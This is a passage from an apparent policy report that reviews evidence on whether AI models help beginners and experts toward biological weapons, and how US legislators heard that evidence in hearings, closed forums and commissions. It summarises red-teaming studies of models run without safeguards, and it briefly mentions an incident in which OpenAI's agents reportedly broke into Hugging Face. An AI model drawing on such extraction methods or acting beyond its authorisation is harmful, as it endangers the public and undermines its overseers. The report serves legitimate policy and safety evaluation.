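| Knowledge benchmark: a model answers a fixed set of hard questions | Whether the model knows what specialists know | Far. Nobody has to use the answers |
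| Controlled trial: people get either AI and the internet or the internet alone, then do the same tasks | Uplift | Far if the task is a written plan, closer if it is laboratory work, though researchers use harmless materials and supply the equipment |
| Expert review: a panel weighs the existing studies | What the studies support when taken together | No closer than the studies themselves, and the conclusions can go out of date |

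### The evidence in 2023 and 2024

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), published the day after Dario Amodei's Senate testimony, describes the work behind his warning. Biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours trying to get harmful information out of a model, using an interface without the monitoring applied to public users. The model sometimes gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers. Such answers were infrequent in most areas, but there were signs that larger models were more capable.

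Anthropic thought that AI without safeguards could help an attacker work faster than with the internet alone, and that the effect was probably small but growing fast. It apparently hadn't measured the effect, because the same post lists a comparison with a search engine as an important experiment to run. The senators therefore heard an informed opinion about uplift, based on experts' conversations with a chatbot.

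RAND (2024) compared attack planning with and without AI, apparently in the study that Jeff Alstott had been unable to discuss when a senator asked him about it in September 2023. Researchers played hostile groups planning a biological attack. All the teams had the internet, and some, chosen at random, also had an AI model. Experts scored the plans, and the teams with AI did not do significantly better. This gave little support to Alstott's claim that AI could already help terrorists with such attacks. It didn't refute the claim either, since the models often refused to answer and a determined attacker might have got around the refusals.

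OpenAI published a larger experiment in January 2024, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. The biologists used a research version with fewer refusals, so refusals probably don't explain the small effect.

By 2025 the results had begun to change. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* reports a small controlled study in which beginners with access to the company's newest model did somewhat better at weapons-related planning than those without it, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

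### Tests of knowledge

The Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the non-profit SecureBio, is probably the benchmark that witnesses and companies cite most. It has 322 questions about why an experiment has gone wrong and how to fix it. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts who took parts of the test averaged 22%, while the latest models in May 2026 scored between 55% and 61%.

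The experts' average of 22% is better than it sounds because the marking is strict. Each question gives four to ten statements, and the person or model must pick out exactly the true ones. Random guessing would have a 1 in 16 chance of success with four statements and a 1 in 1,024 chance with ten. The gap between models and experts is still large, which is good reason to believe that models have specialist knowledge.

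Models that score well on the virology test may be much worse at using what they know. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanied a new AI model, describes the test as a measure of relevant virology knowledge, not of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Beam's score covers only the 107 questions without images, out of 279 in the version the report describes. A legislator who hears that a model "beat the experts" should ask which questions it answered.

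Models do worse on other tests. In 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8% on a benchmark about correcting laboratory protocols, compared with 54% for experts.

#### Beginners at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could use the information the models provide. They gave beginners eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks, some with AI and some with only the internet. On the virology test, beginners scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, above the experts' 22.2%.

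With AI, beginners' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of between three and four times. The headline figure of "4.16 times more accurate" (95% interval, 2.63 to 6.87) is higher because it compares the odds of a correct answer rather than the percentage of correct answers.

The comparison with experts is also weaker than it looks. Only ten people answered the written and multiple-choice questions, although each answered many. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the study was designed to give beginners ample time. The models often scored higher alone than when beginners used them, so some participants must have overruled correct answers or asked poor questions.

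AI gave people no advantage in a long virology design exercise, where those with it scored 53.4% and those without it scored 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this removed most of the benefit. If so, much of AI's help lies in finding the right source. However, refusals and a missing part of the instructions also affected this exercise.

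Nearly 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. That is worrying, but the researchers used exam questions and computer tasks, and the safeguards might be more likely to block a direct request for a weapon.

### The randomised trial in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the question legislators have been asking. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

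The participants worked for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, in up to 39 sessions of four hours each. Staff told them what to achieve but not how to do it, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Together, the five tasks resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but they used a harmless virus. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

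Before the trial, the researchers registered their main measure, which was the share of people in each group who completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759).

Most of the other results favoured AI, including the success rates in four of the five tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, though the difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. People with AI also got further through the procedures. At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more of them completed the step than people without AI.

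Because so few people finished, the researchers afterwards pooled the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10% of beginners could complete a task with the internet alone, the best guess for beginners with AI would be 14%, but anything from 7% to 26% would be compatible with the estimate. In the same model, the estimated gain for the whole core sequence was only 1.32, so multiplying 1.4 by itself for every step of a longer project would be a mistake.

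So one witness could truthfully tell a committee that AI gave beginners no significant help, and another that it probably raised their chances by 40%. The first claim would come from a trial that turned out too small to detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The second claim would come from an analysis that the researchers devised after seeing how few people had finished.

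The trial is also a reason to be cautious about expert forecasts. Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 12% of beginners to succeed without AI and 27% with it. They overestimated both how many would succeed without AI and how much AI would help.

An attacker would face difficulties that the participants did not. The participants had a working laboratory and materials, and they did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. But an attacker could practise for longer than eight weeks and would have newer models.

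#### Was it the hands or the advice?

Many biologists would attribute the result to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people get from doing experiments and can't easily learn from text. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits this explanation.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) think this is only part of the explanation in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, they reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one task, in which people had to choose the right pieces of DNA before doing any practical work. In the original coding, 56 people in the AI group had requested the correct pieces and only 12 finished the task, which suggested a lack of practical skill. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right pieces and a suitable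 method, so the success rate at the practical stage could have been 12 in 29 (41%) instead of 12 in 56 (21%).

Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given bad advice at this stage, and that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. This is the best available reason to expect a bigger effect in a new trial, but it doesn't prove there would be one, because people who chose the wrong DNA might also have been clumsy in the laboratory. The figures also cover only the AI group, so they don't show whether people without AI chose any better.

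SecureBio's scientists disagree with those who find the practical barrier reassuring. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to biological harm needs only basic laboratory skills. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed veterans of cold war weapons programmes, argued in Hindustan Times that there is a different obstacle, because a person who needs a model's help can't tell when the help is wrong. Her point fits what happened in the trial, but how strong it is depends on how often models are wrong, which has been changing.

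### Skilled users and expert reviews

AI may give the most help to people with some training. Developers now test for this and report the results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. In tests for its 2026 models, Anthropic found that biologists with doctorates who used AI worked much faster and wrote better protocols for difficult virology experiments than those with only the internet. Hindustan Times reported that all the protocols still contained critical errors. The models also tended to encourage bad ideas. When experts used Anthropic's Mythos to plan a catastrophic biological agent, one evaluator noted that some of its suggestions would guarantee failure.

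These tests show uplift on written tasks for the people most able to use it. Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of trained biologists doing the work in a laboratory, which is a serious gap in the evidence.

Expert reviews gather such results for readers who can't assess them one by one. In 2025 a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed AI tools for biology and concluded that they could design molecules such as toxins but not yet a new virus able to reproduce itself. That conclusion was soon out of date. By August 2026 Stanford University and the Arc Institute had reported complete genomes designed with AI's help, 16 of which produced working viruses, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. These viruses infect bacteria, not people, so the result is still a long way from an engineered pandemic.

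The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by Bengio and colleagues, leans towards real uplift but does not settle how large it is. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the reviewers saw substantial uncertainty about real-world risk because making a weapon involves practical barriers. Bengio and colleagues also point out that most tests examine one AI tool at a time, though an attacker could combine several, and that chemical weapons have received less attention than biological ones. A committee will therefore get a less detailed answer about nerve agents than about viruses.

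Some specialists think chatbots should not be the main worry. Enikos' Greek account of a September 2026 *New York Times* analysis cites the Stanford biologist Drew Endy, who considers chatbots' net effect on today's risk relatively limited. He expects this could change as models built for biological research improve.

### Checking the 2023 forecast

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) forecast that AI might supply every missing step towards a biological weapon within two to three years "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". His spoken version, as Fox News quoted it, did not include that condition.

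The condition makes the forecast harder to check. By the time the forecast's window opened in July 2025, leading developers had begun adding stronger safeguards, so the public was mostly not using the unguarded systems that Amodei had in mind. The Active Site trial is still a fair test of the early part of the forecast, because it ran with the filters switched off and took place just as the window opened. The models in that trial did not fill in all the missing pieces for beginners, and they recommended the wrong DNA.

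The window for Amodei's forecast closed in July 2026. Models improved a great deal during that year, but nobody has published a laboratory trial of what beginners can do with the later ones. The nearest evidence is Anthropic's own testing, in which even trained biologists using AI produced flawed protocols. On the public evidence, Amodei was right that models would improve quickly, but his date for when they would supply everything was probably too early, though he had forecast this only as a risk.

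Other claims from the hearings deserve the same treatment.

| Claim | Supported | Contradicted | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2023: AI without safeguards might fill in every missing step by 2025–26 | Models now outscore experts on some knowledge tests | Mid-2025 models did not get significantly more beginners through the core laboratory tasks | Beginners in a laboratory with 2026 models |
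| Alstott, 2023: AI could already help terrorists cause a pandemic | Experts could sometimes get specialist knowledge from models | RAND found no significant improvement in attack plans | Laboratory work with the models of 2023 |
| Murdick, 2023: the information barrier was already extremely low | In the laboratory trial, people without AI finished about as often | Beginners with only the internet scored about 5% on hard virology questions | Whether an attacker needs to answer such questions |
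| Pannu, 2025: biological AI models might one day help design a worse pathogen | AI has helped design working viruses that infect bacteria | Nothing so far | Viruses that infect people |

Tests do not show whether people are actually misusing AI. Enikos reports that in September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked several people who may have been trying to turn pathogens into weapons. This is evidence of interest, but not that they could have succeeded. According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), University of Cambridge researchers found that Boko Haram militants had used several chatbots, including for help with designing explosive devices. The finding shows that some terrorists do use AI, although making explosives is much easier than causing a pandemic.

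New forecasts have the same weakness as the old one. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told The Irish Times that he anticipated a moment of alarm about AI and biology, and potentially a real large-scale bioweapon incident, within a year. Legislators could ask such witnesses for a prediction that will prove clearly right or wrong. For example, Active Site planned a second trial for later in 2026, and a witness could predict what share of the AI group will finish the core tasks.

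### When the key result is confidential

Amodei told the senators that he was describing Anthropic's biology research at "a very coarse level of detail", and offered any of them a private briefing. He had a good reason to withhold the dangerous answers. But his statement and the company's post also left out details that would probably have been harmless, such as how many questions the experts asked, how often the model answered correctly, and what result would have reassured the company. A committee needs those details to judge how strong the finding is.

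The committee also loses the chance for someone else to find a mistake. Rodriguez and colleagues could revise the explanation for the trial's result because they had the participants' transcripts and notebooks. If Active Site had released only a one-page summary, legislators would still believe that 56 people had chosen the right DNA and then failed in the lab.

Active Site shared its data without giving anyone instructions for making a weapon. It used a harmless virus, and a board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts considered the risks before authorising publication. Other testers could avoid much secrecy by also choosing harmless tasks. But harmless tasks can't establish what would happen with a dangerous pathogen, and making parts of a weapon to find out would probably breach the Biological Weapons Convention. A team at Microsoft designed 76,000 altered DNA sequences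 to test whether they could get past screening, but did not make any of them. Hindustan Times reports that the team had been warned that making them might look like weapons development.

Companies could also report results selectively. A company could run ten private tests and tell a committee only about the one that supports its argument for or against regulation. Active Site couldn't do this as easily, because it had registered its main measure in advance and had to report a result that made AI look unhelpful. Companies could do something similar in confidence by giving a government tester the design of a test, and the score that would count as dangerous, before running it. The tester could then announce whether the model had reached that score and keep everything else secret.

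#### Who should run the tests?

In 2023, Anthropic called for impartial third parties to run tests with national security implications. Independence is difficult because the companies have the models, and often the money. Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, told a Senate forum that his firm had been working with AI developers since February of that year, red-teaming their models and running controlled experiments. Even a scrupulous firm's clients could have a say in what it publishes.

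The newer studies also have ties to AI companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, helped fund Active Site. The Forum had no authority over the trial's design, but it had a representative on the board that authorised publication. Zhang was at Scale AI during the study of beginners and has worked at OpenAI since June 2026. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times, so the two companies could provide two-thirds of the money.

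These concerns don't justify dismissing the results, and testers could learn very little without access to the companies' models. But a committee should ask who chose the test, who paid for it and who could have stopped its publication. If the answer to all three is a company whose model was tested, the result is not independent, even if the scientists are good.

#### What a private session can add

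Some results will have to stay secret, and for those a private session is better than nothing. Members could use it to ask how many people took part, what resources the comparison group had, whether the safeguards were on, and what the company's less dramatic tests found. They should bring a scientist who has clearance and doesn't work for the company, since a politician alone is unlikely to notice what is missing from an alarming slide.

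A committee could agree on a short public statement with the company before the session ends, so that outsiders can check at least part of what members hear. The statement could give the size of the test, what it compared and whether the model crossed the danger threshold, which is enough for other scientists to start asking questions.

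## Closed forums, working groups and commissions

In the autumn of 2023, while Senate subcommittees questioned witnesses in public, four senators ran a separate series of meetings on AI that were closed to the press and public. More than 150 experts took part. Most submitted written statements that anyone can read, but to learn what was said in the meetings, outsiders depend on what participants chose to tell reporters.

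### The AI Insight Forums

Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader of the Senate, announced the forums in June 2023. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, reports that Schumer thought traditional committee hearings were not enough for a technology that might make the world unrecognisable within a few years. Schumer's co-hosts were Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich.

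The four called themselves the Senate AI Working Group. In their later roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they wrote that AI did not fall neatly within any one committee's jurisdiction. The group began with three briefings for senators in the summer of 2023, the last one classified, and then held nine forums between 13 September and 6 December.

The hosts chose the guests, looking for AI developers, businesses that use AI, chip and software suppliers, and people from universities, think tanks, unions and civil rights groups. No rule let other senators add a guest, but having two hosts from each party probably gave some of the protection that minority witness rules give at a hearing.

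Miller counted 108 participants in the first six forums, of whom 44 came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities. Industry's share was larger at the first forum, where about 60% of the guests were well-known figures from technology companies, including Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg. At least five people appear on the guest lists of two forums, including Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alex Karp, head of the defence software company Palantir.

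Each participant could submit a statement of up to five pages beforehand, according to *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023). The senators then acted as moderators. More than 65 senators attended the first forum, but they were not allowed to ask questions. Later forums were shorter, often two hours in two halves. In his opening remarks at one of them, Schumer called a balanced group a top priority (Vote Smart, *Statements From The Sixth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

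Afterwards the hosts published the participants' names and links to their statements, but no full account of the discussion. For the forum on doomsday scenarios, *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from the Office of Senator Chuck Schumer, lists statements from 15 of the 17 experts.

### The forum on "doomsday scenarios"

Schumer opened that forum, on 6 December 2023, by asking each guest for a "p(doom)" and a "p(hope)" in thirty seconds or less. P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. He was asking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, so the answers had little bearing on whether someone could use a chatbot to help make a weapon.

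Several guests said zero. Stuart Russell, who had testified in public that July, told Miller that the guests who said zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. If he was right, the senators learned something useful about bias, but the public can't check his claim without knowing who said zero. Guests also had interests other than money from AI companies. Malo Bourgon, for example, runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that exists because people worry about AI.

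Bourgon put the risk in the double digits but didn't think a more precise number would be useful, because all the usual estimates were unacceptably high. An OpenAI executive gave the New York City Council much the same answer in 2026. Russell rejected the question because the risk depends on what people decide to do about it.

The written statements are more informative, and they show how little the participants agreed on what the subject was.

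#### Bourgon and Omaar on the wrong kind of doom

Bourgon wrote almost entirely about loss of control. He argued that developers would probably soon build AI that surpasses people at most mental tasks, and that nobody understands how such systems work inside. Building them without that understanding, he argued, would most likely result in human extinction. He accepted that the AI of 2023 posed no such threat.

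He wanted a new government office with the power to license the most advanced AI development. Until the office existed, he wanted companies to be required to test their models for dangerous abilities and report the results to the government, which could halt development in an emergency. He also proposed a registry of advanced AI chips and an international coalition whose members would agree not to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe.

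Only the testing requirement would do much about misuse in the near term. A chip registry would help the government find a company training a very large model, but it would do nothing about a terrorist using a commercial chatbot.

Hodan Omaar, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, was much more sceptical. In her *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, she objected to the phrase "God-like AI" and compared the alarm with earlier fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. That did not happen, and she thought stopping the research would have been a mistake.

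The comparison with the Large Hadron Collider works better against fears of accidents than against fears of misuse. Physicists could point to cosmic rays, which had been hitting the Earth at higher energies than the collider's for billions of years without destroying it. There is no equivalent reassurance about AI and biological weapons. Some people have also tried to start epidemics, whereas nobody was trying to create a dangerous black hole.

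Omaar listed misuse as one of three ways very advanced AI could cause catastrophe, with the example of someone tricking a model into explaining how to design a pathogen. But her main proposal was an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial life, that would develop tests for AGI and raise the alarm if anyone built it. A model could help someone make a weapon long before it passed such a test.

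Her argument about scientific panels was stronger. Others had suggested copying the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and she cited critics who warned that research on AI safety was too young for such a panel, which might produce a fragile consensus from very little evidence. That was a reasonable worry in late 2023, before anybody had published a controlled trial of AI and biology.

#### Titus asks for a baseline

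Alexander Titus, a scientist at the University of Southern California who had run biotechnology policy at the Department of Defense, discussed only biological weapons. Titus (2023), in *Written statement of Alexander J. Titus*, told the senators that he had spoken to many people who were testing whether chatbots could help with such weapons. All the assessments he had seen found that the models could compile useful information. He asked each team how much of that information was already on the internet, and to his knowledge nobody had yet made the comparison.

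This was the right question, though RAND and Rocco Casagrande's firm were already running such experiments. Casagrande also attended the doomsday forum and may have corrected Titus there, but no public record shows that he did.

Titus also described tests that would put numbers on the danger:

- how well AI systems can generate entirely new DNA sequences, compared with improving existing ones;
- whether DNA companies' screening misses AI-designed sequences more often than sequences designed by a human expert.

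Microsoft's later work on altered DNA sequences addressed part of the second question. Titus thought this sort of evidence should come before broad regulation. He warned that frightened legislators could restrict AI in biology, and that people would then die without medicines it would have helped develop. Still, he saw good reason to strengthen screening at DNA companies immediately, because an AI-designed sequence is harmless until somebody makes it.

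#### Ng's arithmetic

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs an AI investment fund, published his own account a week later in *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them* (Ng, 2023). He described giving GPT-4 a pretend function that would start a nuclear war and asking it to cut carbon emissions. However he phrased the request, the model never used the function. He concluded that the chance of AI wiping people out by accident was vanishingly small, but one test of one model is weak evidence for that conclusion.

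He took misuse more seriously and called it the main doomsday risk that deserved more study. But he had seen no evidence that AI would make a biological attack much easier, and he used Amdahl's law to explain why it might not. Amdahl's law is a rule from computing about how much a job speeds up when only part of it gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the work that the tool affects and *s* is how many times faster it makes that share. If planning is 10% of the effort of an attack and AI makes it instant, the attacker still has 90% of the work to do, so the whole attack goes only about 1.11 times as fast.

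The arithmetic is correct, but it measures effort, and legislators mostly care about how many people could succeed. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that 1,000 people attempt an attack, 10% of them get through the planning, and 20% of those complete the rest, so 20 succeed. If AI raises the share who get through the planning to 50%, 100 succeed, even though planning is only a tenth of the work. A small step can matter a lot if most people fail at it. The Active Site trial gives some reason to think such steps exist, since many of its participants went wrong when choosing DNA, before doing any laboratory work.

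Ng worried about companies using regulation to shut out competitors, and about restrictions on openly shared models. But he supported making companies that manufacture biological material check their orders and customers more rigorously. So two of the guests most wary of regulation backed the same safeguard as the most alarmed public witnesses.

### What the Senate roadmap said about weapons

The working group published its roadmap in May 2024. Its most prominent proposal was to raise federal spending on non-military AI innovation to at least $32 billion a year.

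Chemical and biological weapons come up in two places. In a list of defence spending priorities, the senators supported funding for agencies to assess and reduce AI-enhanced chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They also wanted research on AI-assisted chemical and biological synthesis, with safeguards against dangerous synthetic materials and pathogens. In the chapter on national security, they wrote that AI could increase the risk from bioweapons and encouraged committees to consider two national commissions' recommendations, including ways to stop adversaries from obtaining what they need for an AI-enhanced weapons programme.

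| What a forum participant proposed | The closest item in the roadmap |
|---|---|
| License the most advanced AI development (Bourgon) | Committees should work out when the law ought to require testing before release |
| Keep a registry of advanced AI chips (Bourgon) | Committees should look into security mechanisms built into chips |
| Set up an institute to detect AGI (Omaar) | Committees should define AGI with experts and assess its likelihood and risks |
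| Measure how much AI adds to existing biological risk (Titus) | Committees should support standard methods for testing AI risks |
| Screen DNA orders more strictly (Titus and Ng) | Congress should fund safeguards against dangerous synthetic materials and pathogens |

The last row is the most surprising because the roadmap never mentions screening by name. The senators said they were listing areas of consensus, and experts who disagreed about nearly everything else agreed on screening. The senators may have thought that President Biden's executive order had dealt with it. If so, they overlooked the gap that Tom Inglesby had publicly pointed out in November 2023.

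The passage on adversaries also concerns a different threat, since a weapons programme suggests a hostile government, which can hire trained biologists. Most witnesses at the public hearings had told senators about individuals and small groups who lacked that expertise.

Schumer left the details open because he did not want to wait for one huge plan and expected committees to turn the roadmap into separate bills, according to Miller, Lennett and Hendrix (2024), in *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*. Rounds had told reporters in December that the group was considering "five or six" bills, but he would not name them, as Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023) reports. But a committee writing a bill on biological misuse would have found the roadmap less useful than the thresholds that Jeff Alstott of RAND had included in his written statement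 for a public hearing.

Unlike a British select committee, the senators did not say who had suggested what, so it is impossible to tell how much of the roadmap came from the forums. The similarities in the table could come from the forums, the public hearings or lobbyists who met the senators' staff.

### The case against closed sessions

Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator who attended the first forum, said that private sessions for technology giants set a "terrible precedent" for writing laws. The fullest version of this objection came three years later, in November 2026, when Democrats were about to take control of the Senate. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) urged the next majority leader to hold public hearings. Hickok and Rotenberg run the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which campaigns for public participation in AI policy,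 and in June 2023 they had asked Schumer to open the meetings.

They object that technology executives got extraordinary access to senators while nobody outside could assess the executives' claims, and that the Senate never released a comprehensive record. They also think the secrecy contributed to the failure of several AI bills, including ones on election deepfakes and privacy, because the press and public understood little about the proposals or why they were needed.

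The complaint about the record is mostly right. The hosts said they wanted experts to challenge each other, and statements written beforehand can't show how they replied. The statements are still a useful public resource, because without them nobody could compare Bourgon's position with Titus's.

At her own public hearing, Senator Maggie Hassan repeated a story about Meta's AI system and biological weapons from a closed forum held the week before. Zuckerberg was a guest at the forum, so Meta had a chance to reply, perhaps by arguing that the same instructions were on the internet. Hassan mentioned no reply, and outsiders can't find out whether there was one. Her witness had to respond to what may have been only one side of an exchange.

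Hickok and Rotenberg are less convincing about the failed bills. The forums did not replace public hearings. In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks*, Schumer told the Senate in October 2023 that committees had already held more than 15 hearings on AI that year. Two years of public testimony in favour of mandatory gene synthesis screening had not produced a law by the end of 2025. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations, and we cannot know whether they would have stayed if the forums had been public.

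Their argument is more plausible if it is about how Schumer used his time. As majority leader, he largely decided which bills reached a vote, and he spent the autumn of 2023 hosting discussions. He might have achieved more by using those months to push one narrow bill, but that would be equally true if the discussions had been public.

### The case for closing the doors

Supporters of closed sessions can say that privacy makes people more candid, allows a longer conversation and lets experts discuss details that would be dangerous to publish. Schumer himself used the defence of candour, saying after the first forum that the participants had "talked to each other unvarnished" (Schumer, *TRANSCRIPT*).

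Theory gives this some support, because a meeting without cameras should reduce the reward for posturing, which drove out neutral witnesses in Park's experiment. Some participants also found the forums better than they had expected. Mark Surman of the Mozilla Foundation, which supports open software, had expected others to present openly shared AI models as a security threat, and was surprised that the discussion was not divisive. The Republican senator Cynthia Lummis said she had expected nothing from the first forum but learned a lot.

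But a meeting may be calm just because people are being polite. The most useful candour about misuse would be an employee admitting that a company's own tests were worrying, or that its public warnings had gone beyond its results. Nobody has reported such an admission at the forums. Several of the guests were also heads of companies, who are practised at guarding information even in private.

The forums allowed little sustained discussion. With 17 guests in two hours, each would have had about seven minutes even if the senators had not spoken. Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant at the fourth forum, told Miller that there was no time to raise her hand again. Alstott's public hearing had only three witnesses, so senators could ask him follow-up questions to press him on his claims.

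The doomsday forum was unclassified, and the room held more guests and congressional staff than usual, so nobody could responsibly have described a workable route to a weapon there. The classified briefing that senators had attended in the summer was a better setting for such detail.

Attendance is a further problem, because only the people in the room benefit from an unrecorded discussion. About two-thirds of the Senate attended the first forum, but apart from the hosts, only two senators attended even part of the forum on doomsday scenarios. The other 94 could read the written statements but had no record of the discussion.

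How much privacy a meeting needs depends on the reason for it. If the hosts want to protect dangerous details, they need to close only the part of the meeting where those details come up. If they want candour, they could meet in private and publish an edited transcript a few weeks later, letting participants remove what is dangerous but not what is merely embarrassing. Some guests would then speak more carefully, but that seems acceptable, since legislators have little use for a claim about weapons that its author won't defend in front of other experts.

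### A private briefing in September 2026

On 16 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who usually votes with the Democrats, held a closed briefing on the dangers of AI. The speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI; Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face.

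*Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reports that the briefing was due to last an hour, with no speakers scheduled from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. Critics had said the first Insight Forum included too many technology executives. This briefing had the opposite problem, since senators could not ask OpenAI about its own agents.

Sanders had invited both parties, but only one Republican senator, John Kennedy of Louisiana, took part. HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), which relies on NBC News for the attendance, adds that nobody kept minutes or testified under oath. Hinton then told reporters outside that Congress had "maybe a year" to put safeguards in place. Fox News's *Reporter's Notebook* (Pergram, 2026) opened with that warning and noted that political gridlock and the midterm elections could delay legislation.

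The public therefore heard the most alarming conclusion and little of the argument behind it, though Hinton explained that AI had begun to design better AI, and that he expected this to get out of control unless somebody acted. A deadline for Congress is even harder to check than Dario Amodei's 2023 forecast, because if September 2027 passes without a disaster, Hinton could reasonably reply that the date marked the last chance to prevent one.

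Hinton's warning was mainly about loss of control. Work on misuse was also happening in private elsewhere. That month Senator Ted Cruz said he was working with two colleagues on a bill to address catastrophic biological and nuclear risks. Semafor reports that AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on draft text that the public had not seen. Those comments could affect the law more than anything Hinton said, and they leave even less of a public record than a closed forum with published statements.

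Sanders had also held a public panel with American and Chinese computer scientists in April 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*, he complained there that the Senate had had "no serious discussion" of the danger that AI could wipe out humanity. Schumer had devoted a forum to that danger in December 2023, but there is no transcript of it. Sanders may not have thought the forum serious, but a transcript would have made it harder for him to dismiss.

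### Three bodies with more time

A two-hour meeting can introduce legislators to a dispute but can do little to resolve it. Three temporary bodies had much more time, from about nine months to more than three years.

| | House Bipartisan AI Task Force | National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology | California working group on frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who created it | The leaders of both parties in the House, in February 2024 | Congress, in a defence law of December 2021 | Governor Gavin Newsom, in September 2024 |
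| Task | Recommend how Congress should support AI and guard against its risks | Review how biotechnology affects national security | Advise the state on rules for the most capable AI models |
| Members | 24 representatives, 12 from each party | 12 commissioners, some from Congress and some from outside | Three leaders from universities and a think tank, with a team of researchers |
| What the public could respond to | No published draft | An interim report and papers on AI and biology | A full draft, open for comments for three weeks |
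| Final report | December 2024 | April 2025 | June 2025 |

#### The House task force

The task force's chair was Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican with a master's degree in AI, and its co-chair was Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat who studied computer science. Its members consulted more than 100 experts through hearings and roundtables. The *Bipartisan House Task Force Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) made 89 recommendations on subjects from farming to national defence, and favoured dealing with AI gradually and sector by sector.

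Misuse comes up in their discussion of open models, which anyone can download and alter. The members found limited evidence for restricting such models, but recommended that Congress evaluate chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats in light of what AI can do. This was a fair reading of the evidence available in December 2024. Their discussion would have been more useful if they had also said what evidence would justify restrictions. Nobody can recall a dangerous open model after its release, so it is better to decide on a threshold beforehand.

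The advantage of this format was that the members did the work themselves. A legislator who has spent ten months on a subject can explain it to colleagues, which is the reason Gilligan and Krehbiel gave for having expert committees. The drawback was that outsiders had no draft to check for mistakes.

#### The biotechnology commission

The commission combined legislators and specialists. Titus told the doomsday forum that he served on it with Senator Young and ten others from Congress, business and academia. The commission had staff and time to study one field in depth, and it published recommendations on AI and biology in early 2024, more than a year before its main report.

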